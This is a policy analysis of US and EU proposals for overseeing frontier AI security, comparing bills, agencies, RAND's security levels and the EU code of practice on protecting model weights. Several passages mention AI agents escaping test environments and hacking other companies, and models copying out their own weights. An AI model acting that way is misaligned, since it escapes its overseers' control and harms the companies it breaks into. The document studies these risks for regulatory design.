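Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced two separate bills in September 2026. One of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act of September 3, concerns organizations that use AI agents, according to Sabin (2026) in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. NIST would have a year to write standards for checking agents' actions, listing every agent on a network and keeping logs that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Good logs could help a developer notice an agent copying model weights, but the bill would not create an overseer of developers.

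The American AI Security Act, which followed on September 18, would create a federal overseer. In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) writes that developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would evaluate whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills presents the bill as a response to the administration's voluntary framework. As Mills describes it, the NSA would examine the models but not the companies' defenses. This is an odd use of the agency, because Congress has already told it to write guidance on preventing AI theft.

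Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would also send models to the NSA. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to do dangerous tasks, with no computing threshold. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would work out how to measure that ability.

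Warner's bill covers security in more detail than the Gottheimer–Lawler bill appears to, but its security measures would be only advisory. The board would recommend cybersecurity measures and develop ways for companies to assess the risk from their own staff. Based on its tests, the NSA would send developers security guidance, which is labeled voluntary in the bill. A company that failed to give the NSA access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without that guidance. The fines would stop once the company received the guidance, even if it didn't follow it. The company could also avoid a penalty by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning.

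The bill had reached the Senate commerce committee by July 21, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026). Sabin also mentions a Warner bill on AI agents that would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell them. Those bodies would assess the sellers' security practices, which is closer to inspecting a company than what the NSA would do under either bill.

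### Incident reports and shutdown orders

Testing before release cannot reveal what goes wrong afterward. Biometric Update quoted Stanford law professor Daniel Ho as saying that such testing "is not enough" and that governments also need reports of actual failures. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require such reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

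The commerce secretary would decide which models the act covers, based on their capabilities or other thresholds. Developers of those models would have seven days to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success. A model's attempt to copy out its own weights would count if it happened outside a testing environment.

The bill also covers near misses in which luck, rather than the company's safeguards, prevented a serious risk. If hackers reached a server storing model weights and a power cut happened to interrupt the download, the company would have to report it, provided the theft would have posed a serious risk. Each report would have to describe any known attacker, method of attack and failed safeguard. A department that received such reports from every developer would learn a lot about weak security across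 the industry.

But the bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the company that filed them or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger, and anyone who learned the facts independently could still sue. The restriction should make companies more candid. However, if a company reported leaving its weights on an unprotected server, the Commerce Department could not use the report to make that company improve its security in general.

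The department could inspect records and issue subpoenas, but again only to enforce the reporting duty. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, so a company that reported a theft 30 days late could owe $60 million.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. Roll Call reported that a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a way to shut down its model, in addition to larger fines for disobeying a shutdown order. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would decide which companies, models and security incidents the law covered. CISA could conceivably include model thefts, though a shutdown order would not affect the thief's copy.

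### The Senate's competing plans

Three senators were negotiating a broader bill in September 2026: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan's summary of Reuters reporting, developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court if the government blocked its model. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

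A duty of care could cover security without mentioning it. But a duty that governs how companies design products applies more naturally to a model's built-in safeguards than to locks and access rules, so whether it covered security would depend on the final wording.

Cruz has a lot of influence over which plan advances because his committee has both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's. He canceled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. He also blocked a Senate bill for an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. That access would have let the board test models, but would not by itself have shown how companies protected them.

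Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles on October 7. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would have to address catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks using AI and agents that escape secure test environments. The listed risks do not include theft of model weights, though a containment standard would help against it. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) treats the document as principles for legislation, not a bill.

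The table compares the proposals up to October 2026:

| Proposal | Host agency | Trigger | Main powers | Security content | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | New independent body | Sophisticated general-purpose models; high-risk uses | License and audit | No separate condition on weights | Outline, September 2023 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Commerce, with CISA writing the security standards | More than 10^26 operations, plus type of model and U.S. users | Review, block, fine | Binding standards for weights; office may verify | Expired January 3, 2025 |
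| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | More than 10^26 operations | Mandatory testing, fines | Access to weights for testing | Sent to committee, September 29, 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce | Thresholds the secretary would set | Collect reports, subpoena, fine | Reports of thefts and credible attempts | Introduced June 25, 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | NIST board; NSA for testing | Ability to do dangerous tasks | Access 21 days before release, fines | Voluntary advice | Sent to committee, July 21, 2026 |
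| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Rules CISA would write | Order shutdowns, fine | Indirect | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | Use of AI agents | Write standards, mostly voluntary | Logs and lists of agents | Announced September 3, 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Most powerful models | Test before release | Tests of the model's hacking ability | Introduced September 18, 2026 |
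| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided | Most advanced models | Duty of care, block | Depends on the wording of the duty | No text, September 14, 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | NIST | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Standards, audit before release | Containment of agents | Principles, October 7, 2026 |

### Commerce pulls ahead

By December 2026 the leading proposals had settled on the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three of them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones:

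- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff had just introduced, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release.
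- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte had not formally joined it.

Hashim and colleagues judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but their comparison covers tests, standards and blocking powers, not the protection of weights. Evaluators inside a company would be well placed to notice poor security, even if nobody had asked them to look for it. The bill also covers internal use, which matters because a spy could steal the weights before a review tied to release began. OpenAI had not yet released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

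*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy document rather than a bill, circulated in November and would make security part of the examiners' job. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Examiners stationed at the companies would have full access to buildings and models, and would test whether the safeguards protected the models from theft and misuse. The document compares them to the Defense Department staff who monitor weapons production in contractors' factories. It shows how a single overseer could test a model and then check that its protection matched the danger.

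### Which agency should do it?

**The NSA** has the strongest claim to expertise in security. It breaks into well-defended foreign networks, so it knows how a skilled hacker would attack a developer, and it has classified intelligence about which developers foreign spies are targeting. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists such intelligence, along with secure computing and knowledge of weapons, among the things only the federal government can offer. The think tank CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that the NSA and CAISI should take the lead in exploring how to protect weights from foreign states. CSET expects this could take years, because it is hard to guard a model while huge numbers of untrusted people use it.

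The NSA's secrecy is useful for handling attack methods, but it would keep the public from judging whether reviews were strict or fair. The agency also has a conflict of interest, because a model that is very good at hacking is both a danger to Americans and a tool the NSA might want. Foreign customers may be wary of a model that an American spy agency handled before release. These objections are weaker if the NSA only advises on defenses and another agency deals with the companies.

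**The Commerce Department** can work more openly, and staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with rigorous evaluations that have earned the trust of industry and government. It also calls CAISI's funding precarious and puts its budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. CAISI's strength in testing models does not qualify it to judge a company's network defenses or staff vetting. The department's mission also includes promoting American business, so its leaders may be reluctant to hold back a product that would sell well abroad.

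**The Energy Department** runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and does classified research, including on nuclear weapons. It could run large models on its own machines and test them for dangerous knowledge that CAISI could not easily handle. It also has long experience guarding secrets that would help a foreign state if stolen. But Biometric Update predicted that having an energy agency approve commercial products would draw scrutiny from industry and civil-liberties advocates, who might prefer a new independent commission.

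**The Department of Homeland Security** is well suited to the defensive side because its agency CISA helps civilian organizations protect their networks. But given the layoffs and leadership problems Lohn described, CISA would struggle to take on a major new task soon.

**An independent body**, like the one in the 2023 framework, would be better protected from a president who wanted to favor one developer or punish another. But it would have to build everything from scratch, including secure offices and a staff with clearances.

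Romney's bill would have divided oversight among agencies, with CISA and the NSA supplying security expertise and the Commerce Department dealing with developers and issuing fines. It would also have required the Energy Department, the NSA and six other agencies to each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, and it authorized $50 million. For security in particular, this division looks better than giving everything to the NSA, which would have to act as a regulator, or to CAISI, which would have to learn network defense.

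Warner's board, by contrast, would include outsiders, among them experts who work for AI developers. These experts would have to stay out of votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers, but they might still help recommend security measures for all companies, including their own.

The bills also differ on whether the government should do the assessments itself. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on private verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for private assessors, suggested that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier labs to cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that audits must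 be mandatory and independent, but did not insist that the government carry them out.

### Could testing make theft more likely?

An overseer that collects model weights for testing creates more copies that could be stolen. Warner's bill would give the NSA access to a model's weights and the software needed to run it, which suggests that the agency would run its own copy. If five developers each released four models a year, the NSA would receive 20 sets of highly valuable weights annually. The access clause has no rules for how the NSA should store the weights or when it should delete them.

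Intelligence agencies guard secrets more carefully than most companies, but they also fail. Starting in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Criminals and foreign states then used the tools, one of which helped spread the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

Warner's bill would also open the testing site to outside researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that supply their software. Before a new model's public release, an electricity company could find out which of its systems the model could break into. But each added user would increase the risk of a leak. The NSA could reduce that risk by letting these users only query the model, since they may not need access to its weights.

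Alternatively, evaluators working inside a company could test models on the developer's own servers. The weights would not have to move, but the government would have to bring its tests to the company. Some of those tests are classified, because questions about building a biological weapon reveal which steps officials consider difficult. Running them on a company's ordinary servers would expose them to its staff and to anyone who had broken in. An isolated room at the developer's site, cleared for classified work, would solve much of this problem, at some expense. A foreign intelligence service might also recruit examiners who have full access, so the overseer would need to vet its own people as strictly as it expected companies to vet theirs.

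### Could reviewers keep up?

If the British estimate that frontier capabilities double every four months is right, a 90-day review like the one in Romney's bill takes up three-quarters of that time. A shorter deadline would delay developers less, but it helps only if reviewers can meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that if a developer may release its model once the deadline passes, a mandatory review is effective only if CAISI has the capacity to finish it in time. Twenty 30-day reviews a year would take 600 days of work, enough to keep nearly two teams busy year-round. Frequent model updates make the problem worse, because Warner's access clause does not say when an altered model counts as a new one.

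Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

The objection about pace applies less to security inspections, because a company's server rooms, access rules and vetting procedures change more slowly than its models. An inspector could check them on a regular schedule, return after an incident or a major change, and report serious weaknesses without delaying any release. An overseer too small to test every new model might still be able to inspect security at five companies.

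## What would a binding standard say, and who would write it?

Someone has to write down what a developer must do before any agency can inspect its security, and the wording determines how much the inspector can enforce. Suppose a company keeps its model weights on well-defended servers, but one engineer has also saved a copy on a laptop, and nobody has stolen it yet. The table gives four ways to word the duty and, for each, what an inspector would have to prove before ordering the company to delete the copy.

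| Wording | Invented clause | What the inspector must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable protection | "A developer shall protect its weights with measures that are reasonable given the harm a theft could cause." | A careful company would not have allowed the copy |
| Named attacker | "A developer shall be able to stop ten professional hackers who spend six months and $1 million trying to steal its weights." | Such a team could get hold of the copy |
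| List of controls | "A developer shall store weights only on servers and shall log every copy." | The copy exists |
| Outside standard | "A developer shall meet the agency's current standard for AI data centers." | The standard forbids the copy |

A duty of reasonable protection, like the one in SB 1047, is flexible but hard to enforce before a theft, because the company could use its own experts to dispute an inspector's view until a judge ruled. Such a duty is therefore more useful for assigning blame after a theft than for preventing one.

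A list of required controls is the easiest kind of standard to enforce. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security rules for industries such as chemicals, electricity and health care. One security manager told them that detailed rules for handling classified information were easier to understand and follow. Others complained that such rules ignore the differences between sites and encourage companies to tick boxes. That is a serious problem for model weights, because a company could install every control on the list and still lose its weights by a route the drafters had missed. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and warned that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for gaps elsewhere.

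A standard that names the attacker a company must withstand makes the company responsible for finding the gaps in its security. An inspector can hire a team of the stated size to try to steal the model weights. If the team succeeds, the company has clearly violated the standard. A failed attempt proves less, because another team might have succeeded. This test doesn't work for the strongest attackers, because no agency can hire a thousand experts for several years to test one company, and intelligence services use techniques that outsiders don't know about.

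Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of rule works best, because little public data exists on how well companies under each kind resist attacks. Many regulators combine several kinds. For model weights, a sensible combination would name the attacker that developers must defend against, list the controls they must use by default, and allow substitutes that a developer can show protect the weights equally well. The payment card industry already accepts substitutes on those terms.

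### RAND's five security levels

A law that requires developers to defend against a particular kind of attacker must describe that attacker. In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | One control it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login |
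| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

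SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, so a company at SL2 may have little protection against its own staff. SL4 and SL5 differ in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. The most capable states can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their full resources for a handful of targets.

At SL5, a developer would keep its weights on the isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody could work near the machines unsupervised. Hardware and software would come only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. The model would take the same time to produce every answer, since variations in timing can leak secrets. An attacker would have to get through eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

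RAND warned that its security levels "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts agreed on the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. A bill that simply required "SL4" would leave a court to settle questions on which the experts disagree.

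Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale beyond weights by proposing five matching levels for know-how, so a law could use similar terms for both.

### How the European Union words its duty

The European Union already combines several of these approaches. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. "Adequate" is as open to interpretation as "reasonable", but following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 is one way to meet the requirement.

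The code's security chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, asks each company to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defenses should stop. The goal must include at least:

- Outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
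- Insiders. The code counts AI models as possible insiders, so a model that copied out its own weights would qualify. California's law leaves this unclear.
- "Other expected threat actors", given what the model can do now and what the company expects it to do later.

The first two groups correspond closely to RAND's SL3. The code covers foreign intelligence services only under the third group, and the company makes the first judgment about whom it expects. A leading American developer would struggle to argue that it did not expect Chinese spies. But even if it named them, the code does not specify how strong an operation the developer would have to withstand.

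The code then requires a company to keep a register of every device that holds model weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, check at least every six months who has access to them, and run background checks on staff who could reach them. The company can phase in these controls as its models become more capable. It may also replace a control with another that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

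The AI Office receives a nearly unredacted report on each model, including how the defenses meet the security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. This lets it compare companies' security, which no American state can routinely do. Companies also promise to report a theft of model weights within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and complained that the code restricts innovation. If Meta offers a model covered by Article 55 in Europe, it must still comply with that article, but it would have to show in some other way that its security is adequate.

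The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of annual sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

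The first test of these powers concerns AI agents, not stolen weights. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not yet shown what protection for weights it considers adequate.

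The case could still affect the security of model weights. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, a company might argue that the exemption also covers a model it has finished training but not released. Signatories to the code are expected to protect models throughout development, but the code is voluntary.

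### Can anyone reach the top levels?

In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Two documents from 2026 suggest that parts of it are now achievable.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security staff from AI developers, published a first draft of a standard in March. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion to spend over several years. Its design cuts the developer's research network off from the outside world and puts the model weights in even more isolated "enclaves" within it. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there.

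A physical limit on the data leaving each enclave would slow a thief who had beaten every other defense. If a connection carried at most 100 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 231 days to leak out, which would give the company time to notice. That limit might be too low for a service with millions of users. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether developers could limit output this way without harming legitimate use.

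The draft also lists problems that its writers have not solved:

- **Training across sites.** Each enclave must fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Developers might be unable to spread a training run over several data centers.
- **Chips.** Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and manufacturers need years to add them.
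- **Staff.** Private background checks may not be enough against foreign intelligence services, so companies may need government help.
- **Poisoned data.** No known method reliably detects training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) was more optimistic about one part of the problem, running finished models. It concluded that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 data centers for this purpose, but that the centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommended them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A law could plausibly require SL5 soon for a model that a few hundred officials use, but not for a public chatbot or for the servers where researchers train new models.

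The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the draft is mainly for companies close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Buildings and chips take the longest, so a law that took effect only once the danger was obvious would leave no time to prepare.

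There are few good public estimates of the cost. Part of it would come from delay. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates, in a context other than security, that a year's delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. If shielding and inspections delayed the opening by three months, a proportional loss would be about $125 million. Slower research could cost more, but people outside the companies can't easily measure it.

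It is also hard to tell which security level developers have reached now. *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few had started on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies do not state this publicly. If the estimate was right, most developers could not then reliably stop a determined insider. They have had more than a year to improve, but American law does not require them to publish their level. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the Task Force's draft, which shows interest in SL5 but not that either company is close to it.

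Since the top level is out of reach for most uses, a law could phase in its requirements. A company might have a year to reach SL2 everywhere and to submit plans for new buildings, then two more years to reach SL3. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly proposes a standard that starts from current best practice and grows stricter in phases.

Lawmakers could also base security tiers on what a model can do, much as section 1513 bases them on risk for defense contractors. A model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon might need SL3 because criminals and terrorists would want it, while one that could automate AI research might need SL5 because a rival state would want it. Regulators would then have to test models before deciding how well developers must guard them, and developers would need warning well before a model reached a higher tier. The European code handles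 this by asking companies to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier.

### Who would write the standard?

Congress could write the security controls into the statute, but it would then have to pass another law whenever they became outdated. It is more likely to set the goal and leave the details to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act would do for minimum framework rules.

Agencies can also be slow. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, according to an official review that Mitch and colleagues cite, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The program's legal authority then expired in 2023. Industry groups may respond faster and know the technology better, but they have reason to set weaker requirements for themselves. The electricity industry's cybersecurity standards left out some of the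 practices that a leading standards organization recommended.

The electricity industry also offers a compromise. Its standards body first ran a voluntary system, which some companies did not fully follow. Since Congress strengthened the system in 2005, the body has drafted standards that become mandatory once a federal regulator approves them. A similar system for AI could draw on developers' engineers without giving the developers the final say. By contrast, independent experts drafted the European code over nine months, taking comments from companies and civil society.

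Several groups have begun work that an American law could use, though none of it is binding yet. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST released in July 2026, examines threats to AI data centers. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft proposes basic defenses and follows the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centers. A NIST workshop agenda from the same month (NIST, 2026) also lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's SL5 draft and a framework from CAISI.

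NIST seems best placed to write the list of controls, because companies and agencies already use its security standards and the Task Force wrote its draft as an addition to one of them. But NIST is not a regulator, so another agency would have to enforce the list. The NSA could advise on attackers' methods.

A law that refers to an outside standard can still go out of date. When a federal agency cites a standard in a rule, it normally adopts a particular edition, and later editions bind nobody until the agency amends the rule. Congress could require a review every two years, the interval that the experts who led work on the EU chapter suggested for their own text. The clause that names an attacker needs less frequent revision. As AI makes hackers more productive, ten professionals with $1 million can do more damage, so a company has to strengthen its defenses to meet the same clause.

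### Small developers and open weights

Much of the cost of security does not depend on a company's size. If a secure network cost $200 million a year, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40 percent of the revenue of one with $500 million. Mitch and colleagues found that small health care providers have struggled even to complete the risk assessments that federal law requires. A strict standard could therefore reduce competition for the largest AI developers, in addition to protecting them from spies.

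Exempting small companies would solve this but weaken security, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. It would be better for the government to help, either by paying for secure data centers that several developers share or by buying computing time in them for its own use. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to the government's staff vetting programs and to its penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Large companies would benefit from these services too.

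Open-weight models need different treatment. The European code ends the duty to protect a model when the company publishes its weights. It also exempts any model less capable than a model already available for download. If Chinese open-weight models are only about eight months behind the frontier, the duty to protect a particular model might last less than a year. The investment in security would still be worthwhile, because the same building and staff could protect the next model.

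The exemption does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A company's model might be worse at writing and mathematics than a free Chinese one but much better at finding software flaws. An overall ranking might exempt that model, even though stealing it would give a thief a hacking tool that was not otherwise available. An American version could avoid this by comparing models on each dangerous ability separately.

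A company that plans to publish its weights would still have to guard them until release. That is reasonable, since it might decide not to publish after its final safety tests. But making it build an SL4 facility for weights it will publish a month later would be wasteful. And if the model is dangerous enough to need SL4, publishing it would do at least as much harm as a theft, and a security standard alone could not prevent the harm from publication.

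## Does disclosure make developers more secure, or is a binding standard needed?

A binding standard is slow to write and expensive to meet, so it is worth having only if disclosure alone leaves model weights too exposed. Applying six of the measures to one hypothetical theft shows how much the disclosure laws achieve.

### A theft that hurts nobody

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year and has spent $6 billion on AI over the past three years. It has spent $500 million on computing to train a frontier model, which it has not released. In its published framework, it promises background checks for staff, a second login step for anyone who opens the weight files, and a yearly review of who has access. It keeps every promise. A foreign intelligence service then recruits one of its engineers, who copies the weights. The company finds out a month later, and nobody has died or been injured.

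The table shows what would follow if each measure were fully in force, including the vetoed SB 1047 and the pending FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Must the company report the theft? | Has it broken a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | No |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | No, unless the new state office adds a duty by rule | No, if the framework was detailed enough |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | No |
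| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, to the attorney general within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Yes, if a court found its protections unreasonable |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | No, if its framework met the federal minimum |
| Section 1513 (defense contracts) | Only if the Defense Department acquired the model and its contracting rule requires a report | Only if the same rule set a higher level of protection |

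Under the state laws, stolen weights count as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A financial loss, however large, is not enough. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property, and New York and Illinois copied this rule.

The company may stay silent about the theft. But if it told a reporter that its weights were safe, it would probably be making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which all three states prohibit. The company also would not have to improve its defenses. Each state requires it to review its framework every year, but the company decides whether an update is appropriate.

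Illinois's auditor might arrive up to a year after the theft and would find that the company had done what it promised. The auditor could criticize the company's internal controls, but under the Illinois General Assembly's text the state may receive only a redacted copy of the report, even if it asks for more. Because the company has broken no rule, an engineer who reported the theft to the authorities would be protected from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause to believe the theft posed a substantial danger. The whistleblower rules start in 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

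SB 1047 would have treated the company very differently. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) listed four things for a court to consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety plan
- how faithfully it followed the plan
- how the plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models
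- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

Following a modest plan would have helped the company's case but not guaranteed that it would win. The bill allowed penalties for violations that led to theft, so if the company lost, it could have owed up to $50 million, a tenth of the model's computing cost. Once the company put the model into commercial use, a senior executive would also have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that the plan was inadequate.

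Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn of the theft quickly. The Act's 24-hour rule for imminent danger could also apply, unlike in the states, because the U.S. House of Representatives text counts the theft itself as an incident. But this developer is too small for an adequacy assessment, so the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would determine whether its security was good enough.

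Section 1513 would probably not apply, since the Defense Department has not acquired the model. Even for models the department does acquire, the security framework enters the contracting rules only "once developed", according to *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026).

Other laws might require disclosure of the theft. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule applies to Google's parent company and Meta, but not to privately held developers.

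### The case for disclosure

Anthropic and California's expert group both favored starting with transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have since supported the Illinois bill, which went further by adding outside audits, the Daily Herald reported.

One argument against a binding standard is that nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, so a detailed rule could lock in mistakes. There are also few people who could check compliance. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added yearly outside audits to SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Lawmakers later dropped the audits, which would have checked only whether each company followed its own plan, an easier task than judging whether the plan would stop a foreign spy.

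This is a good reason to be careful with the highest levels of protection, on which RAND's experts disagreed, but not to go without a minimum standard. Existing inspectors could check, for example, whether anyone keeps model weights on a laptop.

Supporters also point out that the state can enforce a published promise without waiting for a disaster. In the example, California could have sought a penalty if the company had skipped its yearly access review. But vague promises are harder to enforce, so the law gives companies little reason to make specific ones.

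The most persuasive argument for starting with disclosure is probably that rules should follow evidence. According to SB 53's findings, developers' voluntary reporting was not "consistent and sufficient", and later legislation may be needed for smaller companies. Lawmakers could read several years of reports and then regulate the practices that had failed. But this works only if the law collects the right evidence. If companies have to report incidents only after someone is hurt, lawmakers will learn almost nothing about how often developers lose control of their model weights.

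Finally, a public standard shows attackers the minimum security they will face, whereas a company can redact such details from its own framework. This is a modest disadvantage. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about them except the key. Similarly, a rule that two people must approve any copying makes theft harder even if the thief knows about it.

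### The case for a binding standard

The best-known statement of this position is the letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations sent to Senate leaders on September 16. They argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The organizations ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Five individuals also signed, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly.

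The letter cites the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of whistleblowers. It does not mention model weights, so it supports a weight-security standard only by extension. But it also complains that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies keep "their own commitments to security and safety", which applies directly to weight security.

Disclosure could even weaken the incentive to protect weights if lawmakers attached legal immunity to it. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would do this, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), in February 2026. As introduced, it would exempt a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms from its model, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. If terrorists used the stolen model in the example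 to kill hundreds of people, the victims' families would have to prove that the company's modest security was reckless, not merely careless.

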